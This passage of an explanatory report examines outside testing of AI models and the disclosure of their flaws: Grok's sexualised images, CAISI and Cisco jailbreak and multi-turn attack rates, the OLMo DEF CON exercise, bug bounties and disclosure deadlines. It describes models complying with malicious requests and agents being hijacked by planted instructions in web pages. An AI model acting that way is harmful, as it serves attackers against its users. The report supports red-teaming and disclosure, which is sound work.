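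For a random sample of this size, the sampling error in the first total is small, about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is based on far fewer cases, so its plausible range is proportionally wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000.

Other assumptions matter more than chance:

- The sample has to represent everything Grok posted. If users or X had removed the worst images before CCDH collected its sample, the estimate would be too low.
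- The figure of 4.6 million has to be right, since any error in it carries straight through to the result.
- The classification has to be accurate. Judging age from an artificial picture is difficult, and false alarms weigh heavily in a category as rare as 0.5%.
- Readers have to accept the definition. CCDH counted people in swimwear and underwear as well as more explicit images.

The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine of the same days, or 41% of the 4.4 million images it posted. The gap between 41% and 65% is far too large for sampling error, so it probably comes from differences in how the two groups defined and classified the images. Both estimates indicate that Grok produced sexualised images on a very large scale, but neither gives a precise number of victims. CCDH did not examine the users' prompts or the original photographs,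 so it couldn't determine how many images showed real people who had not consented, or how many of the originals were already sexualised.

X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January. Five days later, it announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. CCDH's estimate can't have prompted Ofcom's investigation, which began ten days earlier. News reports and individual examples were enough to justify an investigation, although an estimate of scale may help a regulator decide how serious a breach was.

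Researchers could make these estimates only because Grok answered publicly on X, which gave them both a sample of its outputs and a count of all of them. Outsiders have neither for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, whose conversations are private, or for Grok's separate app and website. AI Forensics also reviewed about 800 images and videos made with that app and website, some much more explicit than those on X, but it found them only because links to them had become public. Those links could show what the tool could produce, but not what share of its private output was similar.

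Counting existing images also spared the researchers the legal risk of asking a model for illegal ones. They still took a risk by studying X, which had sued CCDH in 2023 over earlier research on hate speech. A judge dismissed that case the following year.

### Testing open-weight models locally

In the autumn of 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, ran three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on its own servers and compared them with American models, including GPT-5. It reported that, under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. In simulations, agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions placed where they would encounter them.

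A gap of that size is hard to explain by chance or small differences in set-up. But the US government is competing with China over AI, and the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, presented the results as a reason not to rely on foreign models. Some of the American models were also available only as hosted services, so filters around them may have blocked attacks that a downloaded model had to resist without them. A company that installs DeepSeek's weights without adding filters faces roughly the situation CAISI tested. The result applies less to a customer who uses a well-protected product built on the same weights. CAISI later evaluated other Chinese models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, before it stopped publishing its assessments.

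The network equipment company Cisco tested models from a wider range of developers. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open-weight models. The researchers sent each one 1,024 single prompts designed to make it break its safety rules, then ran attacks over a whole conversation.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded with one prompt | Attacks that succeeded over a conversation |
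|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| Zhipu AI GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Google Gemma-3-1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

On average, the success rate rose from 13% for single prompts to 64% for longer conversations. Phi-4 looked among the safest of the eight models when tested with single prompts, yet more than half of the longer attacks on it succeeded. This is the study's most useful result, and it is a reason to be cautious about any safety score based on single prompts. Part of the rise is expected because a conversation gives the attacker several chances. The paper also slightly overstates the difference by saying that longer attacks were two to ten times as successful, since its own figures range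 from 1.7 to 8.5 times.

Chang and colleagues attribute the differences to how much each developer cared about safety, and they single out Google's Gemma for its balanced results. Their evidence is thin because the Gemma model they tested has only about a billion parameters, far fewer than the others. A model that small may fail to follow a long attack or produce anything a grader would call harmful. They would have had to test a larger Gemma, or check whether the small one could do comparable harmless tasks, to tell whether it was cautious or just not capable enough.

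Cisco has a commercial interest in these findings. It ran the tests with AI Validation, a product it sells, and the paper recommends that organisations adopt "advanced AI security solutions". The paper also acknowledges that a language model judged the responses and that some verdicts may be wrong. The figures for OpenAI's model are still broadly in line with OpenAI's own tests, in which the model refused between 96% and 98% of the time. Cisco's commercial interest gives more reason to doubt the advice than the measurements, because Cisco did not test whether its products would have stopped the attacks.

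Cisco tested the same models that people deploy when they use the released weights unchanged. The developers' partial reply, based on their own documents, is that these weights are an unfinished component. Meta says that those who build on Llama are "in the driver seat" on safety, and Mistral states that its model has no moderation mechanisms.

### What outsiders examine and what they miss

Finding the risks that nobody is looking at requires comparing many studies. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published when they released models with 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. It looked for evaluations of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label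 data and moderate content. It scored each source from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for an evaluation described in enough detail to understand.

Third-party evaluations averaged 2.64 and developers' reports 0.77 on scores that measure how much detail a source gives, rather than the quality of the evaluation. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers collected their material. They found third-party work by searching for evaluations of the subjects being scored, which left out studies that didn't cover those subjects, while a developer's report scored zero on any subject it didn't cover. The 0.77 is puzzling because the paper gives the same average for academic developers, who scored highest among developers, and only 0.56 for industry.

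Outsiders' work is most thorough on bias, sensitive content and unequal performance, all of which a researcher can study by sending prompts to a model and comparing the answers. Sensitive content also gets the most consistent attention from developers, and people interviewed at AI developers said that companies worry it could damage their reputations.

Only about 8% of developers' reports mention the conditions of data workers or moderators, and almost no outside studies cover them. Outside testers cannot find out by prompting a model how many people labelled its training data, in which countries, or what they earned. Energy use is also hard to assess from outside, because an estimate needs figures on computing power and the location of data centres. Developers' environmental reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. One interviewee said that companies "don't want to make themselves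 look bad, so they just don't report anything."

Reuel and colleagues left out biosecurity and similar dangers, as well as the joint evaluations in which METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute study them. Their results therefore don't show how well anyone covers those risks.

Outside evaluators also focus on popular models. They test American models the most, then Chinese models, and others much less. This is sensible if the aim is to protect the most users, but a school or ministry that chooses a smaller model because it handles the local language well may find that no outsider has tested it.

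## Reporting a flaw

A finding leads to a fix only if it reaches someone who can reproduce the problem and change the system. In software security, the finder sends a report to the company, whose triage team checks whether the problem is real, how serious it is, and whether someone has already reported it. AI developers have adopted this process, but it suits faults in their code better than faults in their models' behaviour.

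### What a report must contain

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic asks finders to report each vulnerability separately and to include its type, severity and location, the steps to reproduce it, evidence such as scripts or screen recordings, its possible impact and any suggested fix. It also asks whether they plan to publish.

A report on a model's behaviour needs more, because the same prompt can produce a different answer each time and one product name can cover several systems. A good report includes:

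- the model, its exact version, the product or interface, the finder's location, and the date and time
- the full prompts or other inputs, with any files, tools, settings and system prompt
- the number of trials, the number of failures, and the rule for counting an answer as a failure
- complete transcripts, including trials in which the model behaved well
- the possible harm, the people it would affect, and whether it requires an attacker
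- the policy or claim by the developer that the behaviour contradicts
- any other models that behave the same way, and anyone else who knows about the flaw

Few forms have fields for all of this. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that OpenAI's security form had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Most forms had a field for the model's name but no separate fields for details such as version and access channel. Only two had a field for whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, although the people who receive reports called this critical for deciding what to handle first. Finders can put missing details in a free-text field or an attachment.

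Longer forms help triagers but discourage reporters. FLARE-AI, the form that Longpre and colleagues built, has 6 required fields and up to 30 in total, and shows reporters only the questions that apply to them. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.

Finders should never attach such material as evidence, because possessing or sending it can be a crime even if a model generated it. Of the 12 systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this. FLARE-AI does not accept these reports and directs people to the appropriate authorities.

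### Flaws that appear only sometimes

A triager who repeats the reported prompt and gets a harmless answer can't immediately tell why. The finder may have made a mistake, the developer may have changed the system, or the model's output may have varied by chance.

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. A reported attack that uses text to hijack someone else's AI agent, for example through a web page the agent reads, must work at least 50% of the time. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number of trials. Other safety flaws must be "consistently reproducible", according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*.

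A few trials can't establish that an attack meets the 50% threshold. If it works in 8 of 10 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 44% to 97%, so the true rate could be below half. If it works in 15 of 20, the observed rate is slightly lower, but the whole interval, from about 51% to 91%, is above the threshold.

The triager faces the same uncertainty. If an attack's true success rate is 50%, a triager who tries it ten times has a 38% chance of seeing fewer than five successes. At a true rate of 70%, the chance is about 5%. A finder whose attack is close to the threshold should therefore ask the triager to run more than a handful of trials.

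Finders can also mislead themselves by trying many prompts and reporting the best one. Suppose 50 prompts each work 40% of the time, and the finder tries each of them ten times. The chance that at least one prompt succeeds eight or more times is 46%. To avoid this, the finder should choose a prompt, then run new trials of it and report them all.

The 50% rule keeps triagers from spending time on flukes, but it excludes some serious flaws. A hidden instruction that hijacks an agent 10% of the time would not qualify, even though an attacker could expect it to hijack about 100 of every 1,000 agents that read it. Someone who finds such a flaw should estimate how many people it could affect and ask OpenAI to consider it anyway, since the company makes some exceptions.

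### The OLMo exercise

In August 2024, the Allen Institute for AI, a US research non-profit, invited people at the DEF CON hacking conference to report flaws in its open language model, OLMo. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports, and the organisers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. *To Err is AI* describes the exercise from the judges' point of view.

The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope. They wrote claims into the documentation that no model could meet, so that participants had something to disprove. For each report, the judges asked whether the flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the documentation. The software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide trials in which the model had behaved well.

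Most participants looked for jailbreaks. The judges sent most reports back at the first check, usually because they contained another example of a known kind of failure and no evidence of a systematic one. During the first day, the judges introduced a $50 award for interesting single prompts and kept the $500 award for systematic failures. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the judges stopped paying the $50 award for jailbreaks at the end of that day.

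These decisions frustrated one security engineer, who had relied on single jailbreaks. After several discussions with the judges, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures and won $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. The judges believe he would have given up without the early $50 awards. They recommend that developers focus on systematic flaws but still offer limited recognition for single examples.

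Judges often struggled to decide whether an answer was harmful. The same information might be dangerous or useful depending on who has it, and some material is illegal in one country but acceptable in another. Judging some reports required legal knowledge or the ability to recognise a dangerous chemical formula. *To Err is AI* suggests that developers who can't judge reports about a particular use should consider ruling that use out and training the model to refuse it.

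Changing only the documentation may do little for users. OLMo sometimes gave wrong legal advice, and the paper claims that ruling out this use in the documentation substantially reduces the likelihood of harm among responsible users. But it gives no measurements, and people who never read the documentation could still follow the wrong advice.

Processing the reports also helped the organisers find a fault in their own set-up. When OLMo's filter, WildGuard, detected a harmful request, the system asked OLMo to answer again with an added instruction to refuse. It should have inserted a fixed refusal, which would have made jailbreaks harder. The participants couldn't see this part of the system.

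Each report was a scientific argument, so judging it resembled a small peer review. The judges recommend reputation scores for reporters, published examples of good reports, and a tool that lets people label a model's answers by hand. The exercise gives good reason to think that hackers can learn to collect systematic evidence, but these hackers had judges and helpers in the same room. A company that receives reports online would struggle to give strangers as much help.

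### Where developers accept reports

When OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in April 2023, it excluded model safety issues because they were "not individual, discrete bugs", according to Bizz Buzz (2023). OpenAI directed reports of these issues to a feedback form and offered no reward for them, although it allowed for occasional payments for academic research.

Developers now pay for reports of some of these flaws, but their rules differ. They also disagree about secrecy. Anthropic asks finders not to tell anyone about a vulnerability until the company agrees in writing, while Google plans to publish many of its most valuable reports automatically, according to its *Expanding Transparency*.

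| Developer | Security scope | Safety scope | Jailbreaks | Payment | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its products and systems | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaked company information, evasion of account controls | Excluded from the public safety bounty; private programme for biological risk | Security: up to $100,000 before bonuses. Safety: up to $7,500. Biological jailbreak: $50,000 | No publicity during a fix; non-disclosure agreement for the biological programme |
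| Anthropic | Its infrastructure and code | Reports by email, outside the main bounty | Separate bounties for universal and cyber jailbreaks; others by email | Only the first report of a flaw earns a reward | Written agreement before the finder tells others |
| Google | Vulnerabilities, including three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines | Separate channels for content violations | Excluded if they only produce forbidden content | Varies; can reach $10,000 or more | Reasonable notice before publication; automatic publication of some reports |
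| Allen Institute for AI (2024 exercise) | Not the focus | Any important behaviour that contradicted the documentation | Accepted with evidence of systematic failure | Mostly $50 or $500 | No settled rule |

OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks that only make a model swear or repeat information that anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a maximum reward of $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible flaws submitted with clear steps for reducing the risk.

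OpenAI handles jailbreaks related to biological weapons privately. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer five biosafety questions without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme continuous and doubled the reward. OpenAI selects the participants, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement, so they are closer to invited evaluators than to third parties. Under the GPT-5.5 terms, the agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. This secrecy keeps dangerous material away from attackers, but it prevents outsiders from learning how often the safeguards failed.

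OpenAI pays much more for security flaws. By March 2026 it had rewarded 409, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In November it raised its basic rewards for critical flaws in core products to as much as $30,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The maximum for exceptional findings stayed at $100,000 before bonuses. The $172,000 in the headline is a hypothetical example, not a reward anyone has received, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. In another example, the reward for a one-click takeover of a ChatGPT account rises from $6,500 to $51,577. A researcher who could study either account security or harmful advice has a strong financial reason to choose account security.

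Anthropic has several channels for different kinds of reports. In May 2026, it closed an older disclosure programme and moved it into the public bounty, which excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (Anthropic, 2026). The bounty rules and the company's disclosure policy give different email addresses for reporting these problems. It makes sense to email the address in the bounty rules, which are newer, and copy in the other.

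Anthropic has two further bounties for the jailbreaks that worry it most. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) seeks universal jailbreaks in systems with ASL-3 protections, the stricter safeguards it uses for more capable models. It opened the other bounty, for jailbreaks that unlock Fable's hacking abilities, when it brought the model back after the government-ordered suspension, according to El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026).

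Google will automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn at least $10,000. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix and 7 days after the reward. Finders can remain anonymous and propose edits, and Google will leave out reports from special events that may involve unreleased products. The published reports should show researchers what good evidence looks like, as the OLMo judges recommended. They will reveal less about everyday model failures, because Google directs content violations to other channels and the policy covers only large rewards.

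### CVE numbers, severity scores and coordination centres

The security industry uses shared systems to identify and rank vulnerabilities. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one vulnerability in a public list, so that finders, vendors and customers know they are discussing the same problem. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, using factors such as how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and what damage it does. Scores of 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or more are critical.

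Many vendors assign CVE numbers for their own products. OpenAI (2025) does so for important, exploitable vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but generally not for problems on its own servers. A flaw in a coding tool that customers install could therefore get a number, while a similar flaw in a hosted chat service usually would not. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, so dangerous medical advice would not get a number in either product.

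A practical reason to leave out server-side flaws is that a CVE number helps customers find and install a patch, and customers have nothing to install when OpenAI repairs its own servers. But a company that built a product on the hosted model might want to know that the model had been leaking data or giving dangerous answers, so it could check for harm to its own users.

Statistics on "AI vulnerabilities" can make the CVE system's coverage of model behaviour look better than it is. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues counted 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025, 34.6% more than in 2024. Just over half of the 6,086 they found between 2018 and 2025 involved graphics processors and other AI hardware. Among the 664 with a recorded type of weakness, the most common was cross-site scripting, an old flaw that lets an attacker run code in someone else's browser. The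 counts are approximate because a language model helped decide which CVEs concerned AI. Trend Micro, the security company that published the report, sells protection against such threats.

Severity scores have a similar limitation. CVSS suits a flaw that exposes data or gives an attacker control of a computer, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a jailbreak is. Anthropic uses its own framework for its cyber bounty. According to El lado del mal, the framework considers how widely known a jailbreak is, how easily someone could turn it into a working tool, and how many new capabilities it unlocks. These criteria are sensible, but developers would need to adopt a common scale before anyone could compare jailbreak scores across their models.

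The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University helps people who find vulnerabilities work with vendors to handle them, especially when several companies are affected. Longpre and colleagues report that the center, MITRE and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, have begun to include AI vulnerabilities in their work. Few AI researchers know about these organisations, and the center's form covers vulnerabilities but not every kind of harmful behaviour. The AI Incident Database accepts a much wider range of problems, but the survey found no sign that it coordinates with other organisations after receiving a report.

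### When one flaw affects many models

If a flaw affects several developers' models, Anthropic asks the finder to report it separately to each company. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so a company the finder doesn't contact may not learn of the flaw.

No organisation is clearly responsible for contacting everyone who needs to know about a flaw. The CERT Coordination Center is the best place to seek help if the flaw is a security vulnerability. For other flaws, the finder usually has to decide which developers to approach and fill in each developer's form.

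FLARE-AI would reduce this work by turning one submission into a standard report that it can send to the developers, coordinators and databases the finder chooses. The report is machine-readable, so recipients can sort it automatically. By default, FLARE-AI does not store reports on its server, which limits what an attacker could steal. Still, each additional recipient increases the risk that a working jailbreak could leak.

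CERT, MITRE and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, helped develop FLARE-AI. Security researchers tried early versions by entering flaws they had already found, and their comments led to improvements. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system increases reporting or speeds up fixes.

Confidentiality rules can also prevent finders from reporting a flaw to other affected developers. Anthropic promises never to stop finders from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biological programme put all findings under a non-disclosure agreement, which might have prevented a participant from warning Anthropic or Google about a jailbreak that also worked on their models. Anyone joining such a programme should ask before signing whether they can warn other developers.

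If a company doesn't reply, the finder can ask an outside coordinator to contact it. Anthropic does this when it finds flaws in other people's software. From January 2027 it will aim to do so after 15 days without an answer, down from 30 now, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

### Too many reports

Triagers handle a growing number of reports that contain nothing new. Google receives 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long. Google attributes both increases to researchers who use AI agents to find vulnerabilities and write reports. These figures cover all of Google's vulnerability reports, not just those about AI. Google doesn't say how much the total number of reports has risen, so the share of duplicates may have grown by much less than 15 times.

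Automated reports can also be wrong. Clubic reported that in January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended their bug bounty because they were receiving too many unreliable reports, many of them AI-generated. A maintainer may have to spend hours disproving a false report that took little effort to generate.

Anthropic requires finders to validate every vulnerability and supply a working demonstration. Without further work, it may close theoretical reports and false alarms written by AI. When several reports have the same underlying cause, it pays one bounty. This saves money and triage time but can disappoint someone who independently found the flaw a day later. Anthropic also warns that it may treat reports about permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding tool, as duplicates because it is already working on a broader fix.

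OpenAI's new payments reward careful work with a 15% bonus for a reproducible demonstration. Finders can also earn larger bonuses as they rise through a five-level loyalty scheme, which resembles the reputation system that the OLMo judges wanted. However, the scheme could favour established bounty hunters over a doctor or teacher who reports one serious flaw in a subject they know well.

The large number of reports strengthens the case for a narrow scope. A company can usually confirm a software bug, fix it and close the report. But thousands of jailbreak prompts may exploit the same weakness, and retraining the model may stop only some of them. If a developer paid for every successful prompt, it could spend its budget on variations of a problem it already understood, as the OLMo organisers began to do with their $50 awards.

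A bounty with a narrow scope leaves out many of the failures that outside tests have found. For example, the harmful answers about self-harm and drugs that the Center for Countering Digital Hate collected from OpenAI's model might not earn a reward from the company's safety bounty, because preventing such answers could involve retraining the model and redesigning its safeguards. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that it cannot reward "requests for general product improvements".

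Developers could exclude single jailbreaks from their bounties and still accept evidence of systematic failures, as the OLMo judges did. Finders would have to show how often a failure occurs, under what conditions and why it matters. Triagers would get fewer but stronger reports, although each would take longer to judge. This requirement would not suit an ordinary user who has had one alarming conversation and cannot run hundreds of trials. For such users, developers need a short form and staff who look for patterns across reports, even if no single report qualifies for a reward.

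## Deciding when to publish and checking the fix

A researcher who has reported a flaw still has to decide whether, when, and in how much detail to publish it. Waiting gives the developer time to fix the flaw, but leaves users exposed to anyone else who has found it.

### Immediate publication, a deadline or silence

*Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (Evans, Grosse and colleagues, 2010) described two rival approaches to disclosing software vulnerabilities. Under full disclosure, the researcher publishes the details for everyone. Under responsible disclosure, an early form of coordinated disclosure, the researcher waits to publish them until the vendor has dealt with the problem.

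Publishing a flaw immediately lets users protect themselves, for instance by turning off the affected feature, and gives the vendor a strong reason to hurry. But it also gives attackers the details before there is a fix. Supporters of coordinated disclosure conclude that the vendor should choose the publication date. Google's researchers worked this way for more than a decade before the company set up Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months, and some never came.

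A finder can also stay silent, as governments may do to keep a vulnerability for their own use. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, explain that the debate over this practice depends partly on how often a government's adversaries hold the same vulnerabilities. If they rarely do, secrecy does less harm to the public. A safety researcher has no such use for a flaw, though silence does keep a dangerous technique from people who would not have found it themselves.

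In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the CERT Coordination Center argues against keeping unfixed flaws secret. In its experience, finders who see no responsible way to publish often feel they have to go public to force the vendor to act. A deadline is meant to prevent this by giving the vendor a fair chance to fix the flaw first and assuring the finder that the vendor can't postpone publication forever.

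### Deadlines from 2000 to 2028

In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It may publish sooner if attackers are already exploiting a flaw, and later if the fix requires changes to a standard or a core part of an operating system. It warns vendors before publishing and includes their statements even when it disagrees with them. CERT/CC considers 45 days "a pretty tough deadline for a large organization" and doubts that a shorter one would help.

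Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a vulnerability before publishing it. In February 2015 it added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had a fix nearly ready. Willis (2021) then announced that if the vendor released a patch in time, Project Zero would wait another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users could install the patch.

Project Zero's record suggests that vendors can usually meet such deadlines. By late July 2025, Project Zero had made 2,131 reports with a 90-day deadline and had published only 95 of them without a patch. Since the grace period began, vendors had fixed about 85% of its reports within 90 days and another 12% within the extra 14 days. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and another began releasing security updates twice as often.

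These figures come from the team that designed the policy, and they don't show how quickly the same vendors would have worked without a deadline. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over those without a deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for bugs that others reported. But Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) also found that disclosure speeds patching.

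In November 2026, Project Zero dropped both the 30-day wait and the grace period. It will now publish details a fixed number of days after reporting a vulnerability, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The period is 90 days at first, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The table shows when details would become public under the old rule, set out in Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, and at each stage of the new one.

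| Vendor releases a patch on | Old rule | 90-day stage | 60-day stage | 30-day stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| No date | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

For now, when a vendor patches quickly, the details stay secret for longer than before. If the patch arrives on day 83, users have only a week to install it before the details are published.

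Project Zero blames large language models for the change. The models help attackers find flaws during an embargo and use a patch to work out how to exploit the flaw it fixes, so waiting a month after the patch no longer protects users much. The team also finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it can't keep negotiating with vendors over each one.

Project Zero makes exceptions for flaws under active attack, for details that others have already published, and for vendors that ask it to publish. It may still allow extra time for hardware flaws. Under its old policy, it allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

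Vendors whom Project Zero consulted feared that a sudden change in deadlines would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers, or push vendors to prioritize flaws reported by Project Zero over more severe ones. They also feared that some vendors might stop trying to meet the deadlines. Project Zero phased in the deadlines partly for these reasons.

Project Zero's new reasoning also weakens one of its older arguments for deadlines. It used to say that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helped attackers, because turning a report into a working attack took a lot of skill and effort. If language models now do much of that work, secrecy is less useful, but publishing an unfixed flaw is also more dangerous.

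### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

Rediscovery is the finding of the same flaw by someone else, independently. If others find a given flaw at an average rate of *r* times a year, and that rate stays constant, the chance that at least one of them finds it within *t* years is

1 − exp(−*rt*)

Ablon and Bogart had data on more than 200 exploits for undisclosed vulnerabilities, covering 2002 to 2016. They estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of such vulnerabilities within a year, which corresponds to a rate *r* of about 0.059. A 50% chance of rediscovery within a year would correspond to a rate of about 0.69.

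| Length of embargo | Chance of rediscovery if it is 5.7% in a year | Chance of rediscovery if it is 50% in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 45 days | 0.7% | 8.2% |
| 60 days | 1.0% | 10.8% |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 15.7% |

The formula is an approximation. CyberScoop reports that RAND's own estimate for 90 days was 0.87% and that the share reached only 40% after 14 years. A constant rate would give 56%.

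Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the collection behind the RAND estimate was small and possibly unusual. The estimate also counts only flaws that others found and disclosed, not those that attackers found and kept secret, so the risk to users could have been higher than 5.7% even then.

Rediscovery seems to have become more common, but there is no good estimate of the rate. Google's duplicate reports have increased 15-fold since 2023, although the total number of reports has presumably grown too. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of vulnerabilities that its Claude models have found in other people's software. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity found several entries where a patch seemed to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaw. He also cites a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security company AISLE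 found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

Some maintainers now doubt that embargoes are worth the trouble. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes a message to a security mailing list in which Jeremy Stanley said he was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a researcher had found with a language model. He also worried that providers might train their models on conversations about secret flaws and so reveal those flaws to other users. A researcher who drafts a report with a hosted model should at least check whether the provider may train on the conversation.

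A higher rate of rediscovery strengthens the case for a shorter embargo, but shorter deadlines protect users only if they also make vendors work faster. If each of 1,000 flaws has a 50% chance of rediscovery within a year, others would find about 55 of them in 30 days and 157 in 90 days. Publishing all the flaws on day 30 would therefore expose more of them than another 60 days of secrecy if more than about 100 were still unfixed.

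### Anthropic's deadlines for other people's software

Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic said it too would shorten its deadlines. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that the company finds in open-source software and, with authorisation, in closed-source software. The deadline is currently 90 days for all flaws. For reports made from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days and all others after 45.

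Anthropic gives much the same reasons as Project Zero. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes it as saying that a flaw one model can find is "increasingly likely to be found by another". The company also argues that models can now help write fixes, so maintainers can work faster.

The deadlines are targets, and Anthropic can depart from them in several ways:

- A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days.
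- For a flaw under active attack, the target is 7 days, with a possible extension of another 7.
- Anthropic will agree a separate timetable with the vendor if the software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure, or if the fix requires a change to an internet standard.
- If one pattern affects many projects, Anthropic aims to inform every maintainer before it publishes.
- Findings that no person has reviewed, including those from Anthropic's free code-scanning service, fall outside the new deadlines. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to them.

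Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch comes out before publishing full technical details, down from the current 45. Project Zero has just abandoned a similar wait because it thinks attackers can learn what they need from the patch itself. If Project Zero is right, Anthropic's delay may keep useful information from defenders without keeping it from attackers.

Project Zero and Anthropic also disagree about severity. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, Project Zero argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. That is true, but expected harm depends on both. Project Zero also says it reports only flaws of substantial severity. Anthropic reports minor flaws too, so it has more reason to distinguish between flaws by severity.

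Shorter deadlines leave maintainers less time, and many are already struggling with the number of reports. According to Anthropic (2026), by early November maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported to them, though some reports were only days old. Commenting on Project Zero's new policy, Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted by ITPro, predicted that maintainers were eventually "just going to burn out and give up". Anthropic says it will include a patch or other remedy where possible, and will agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project. But the maintainer still has to check that a suggested patch works and doesn't break anything else.

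Anthropic has also missed its existing deadline. Nearly three weeks after the ledger's launch, Garrity counted ten unpublished findings that were more than 90 days old and another 168 that would reach that age within a month. He works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone could check his figures against the ledger. In November, Anthropic was still holding overdue reports of serious flaws, and it gave the maintainers 30 more days before it would publish.

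A good argument for this leniency is that publishing an unfixed flaw can hurt people who had no say in the delay. But vendors have less reason to hurry if they expect the finder to wait. Project Zero reports extending its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, so its deadlines are much more credible.

### Deadlines for flaws in AI models

Anthropic's 30- and 45-day deadlines apply to flaws that Anthropic reports to others, not to reports about Claude. Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own systems fall under a separate disclosure policy, and anyone who finds one needs Anthropic's written agreement to publish.

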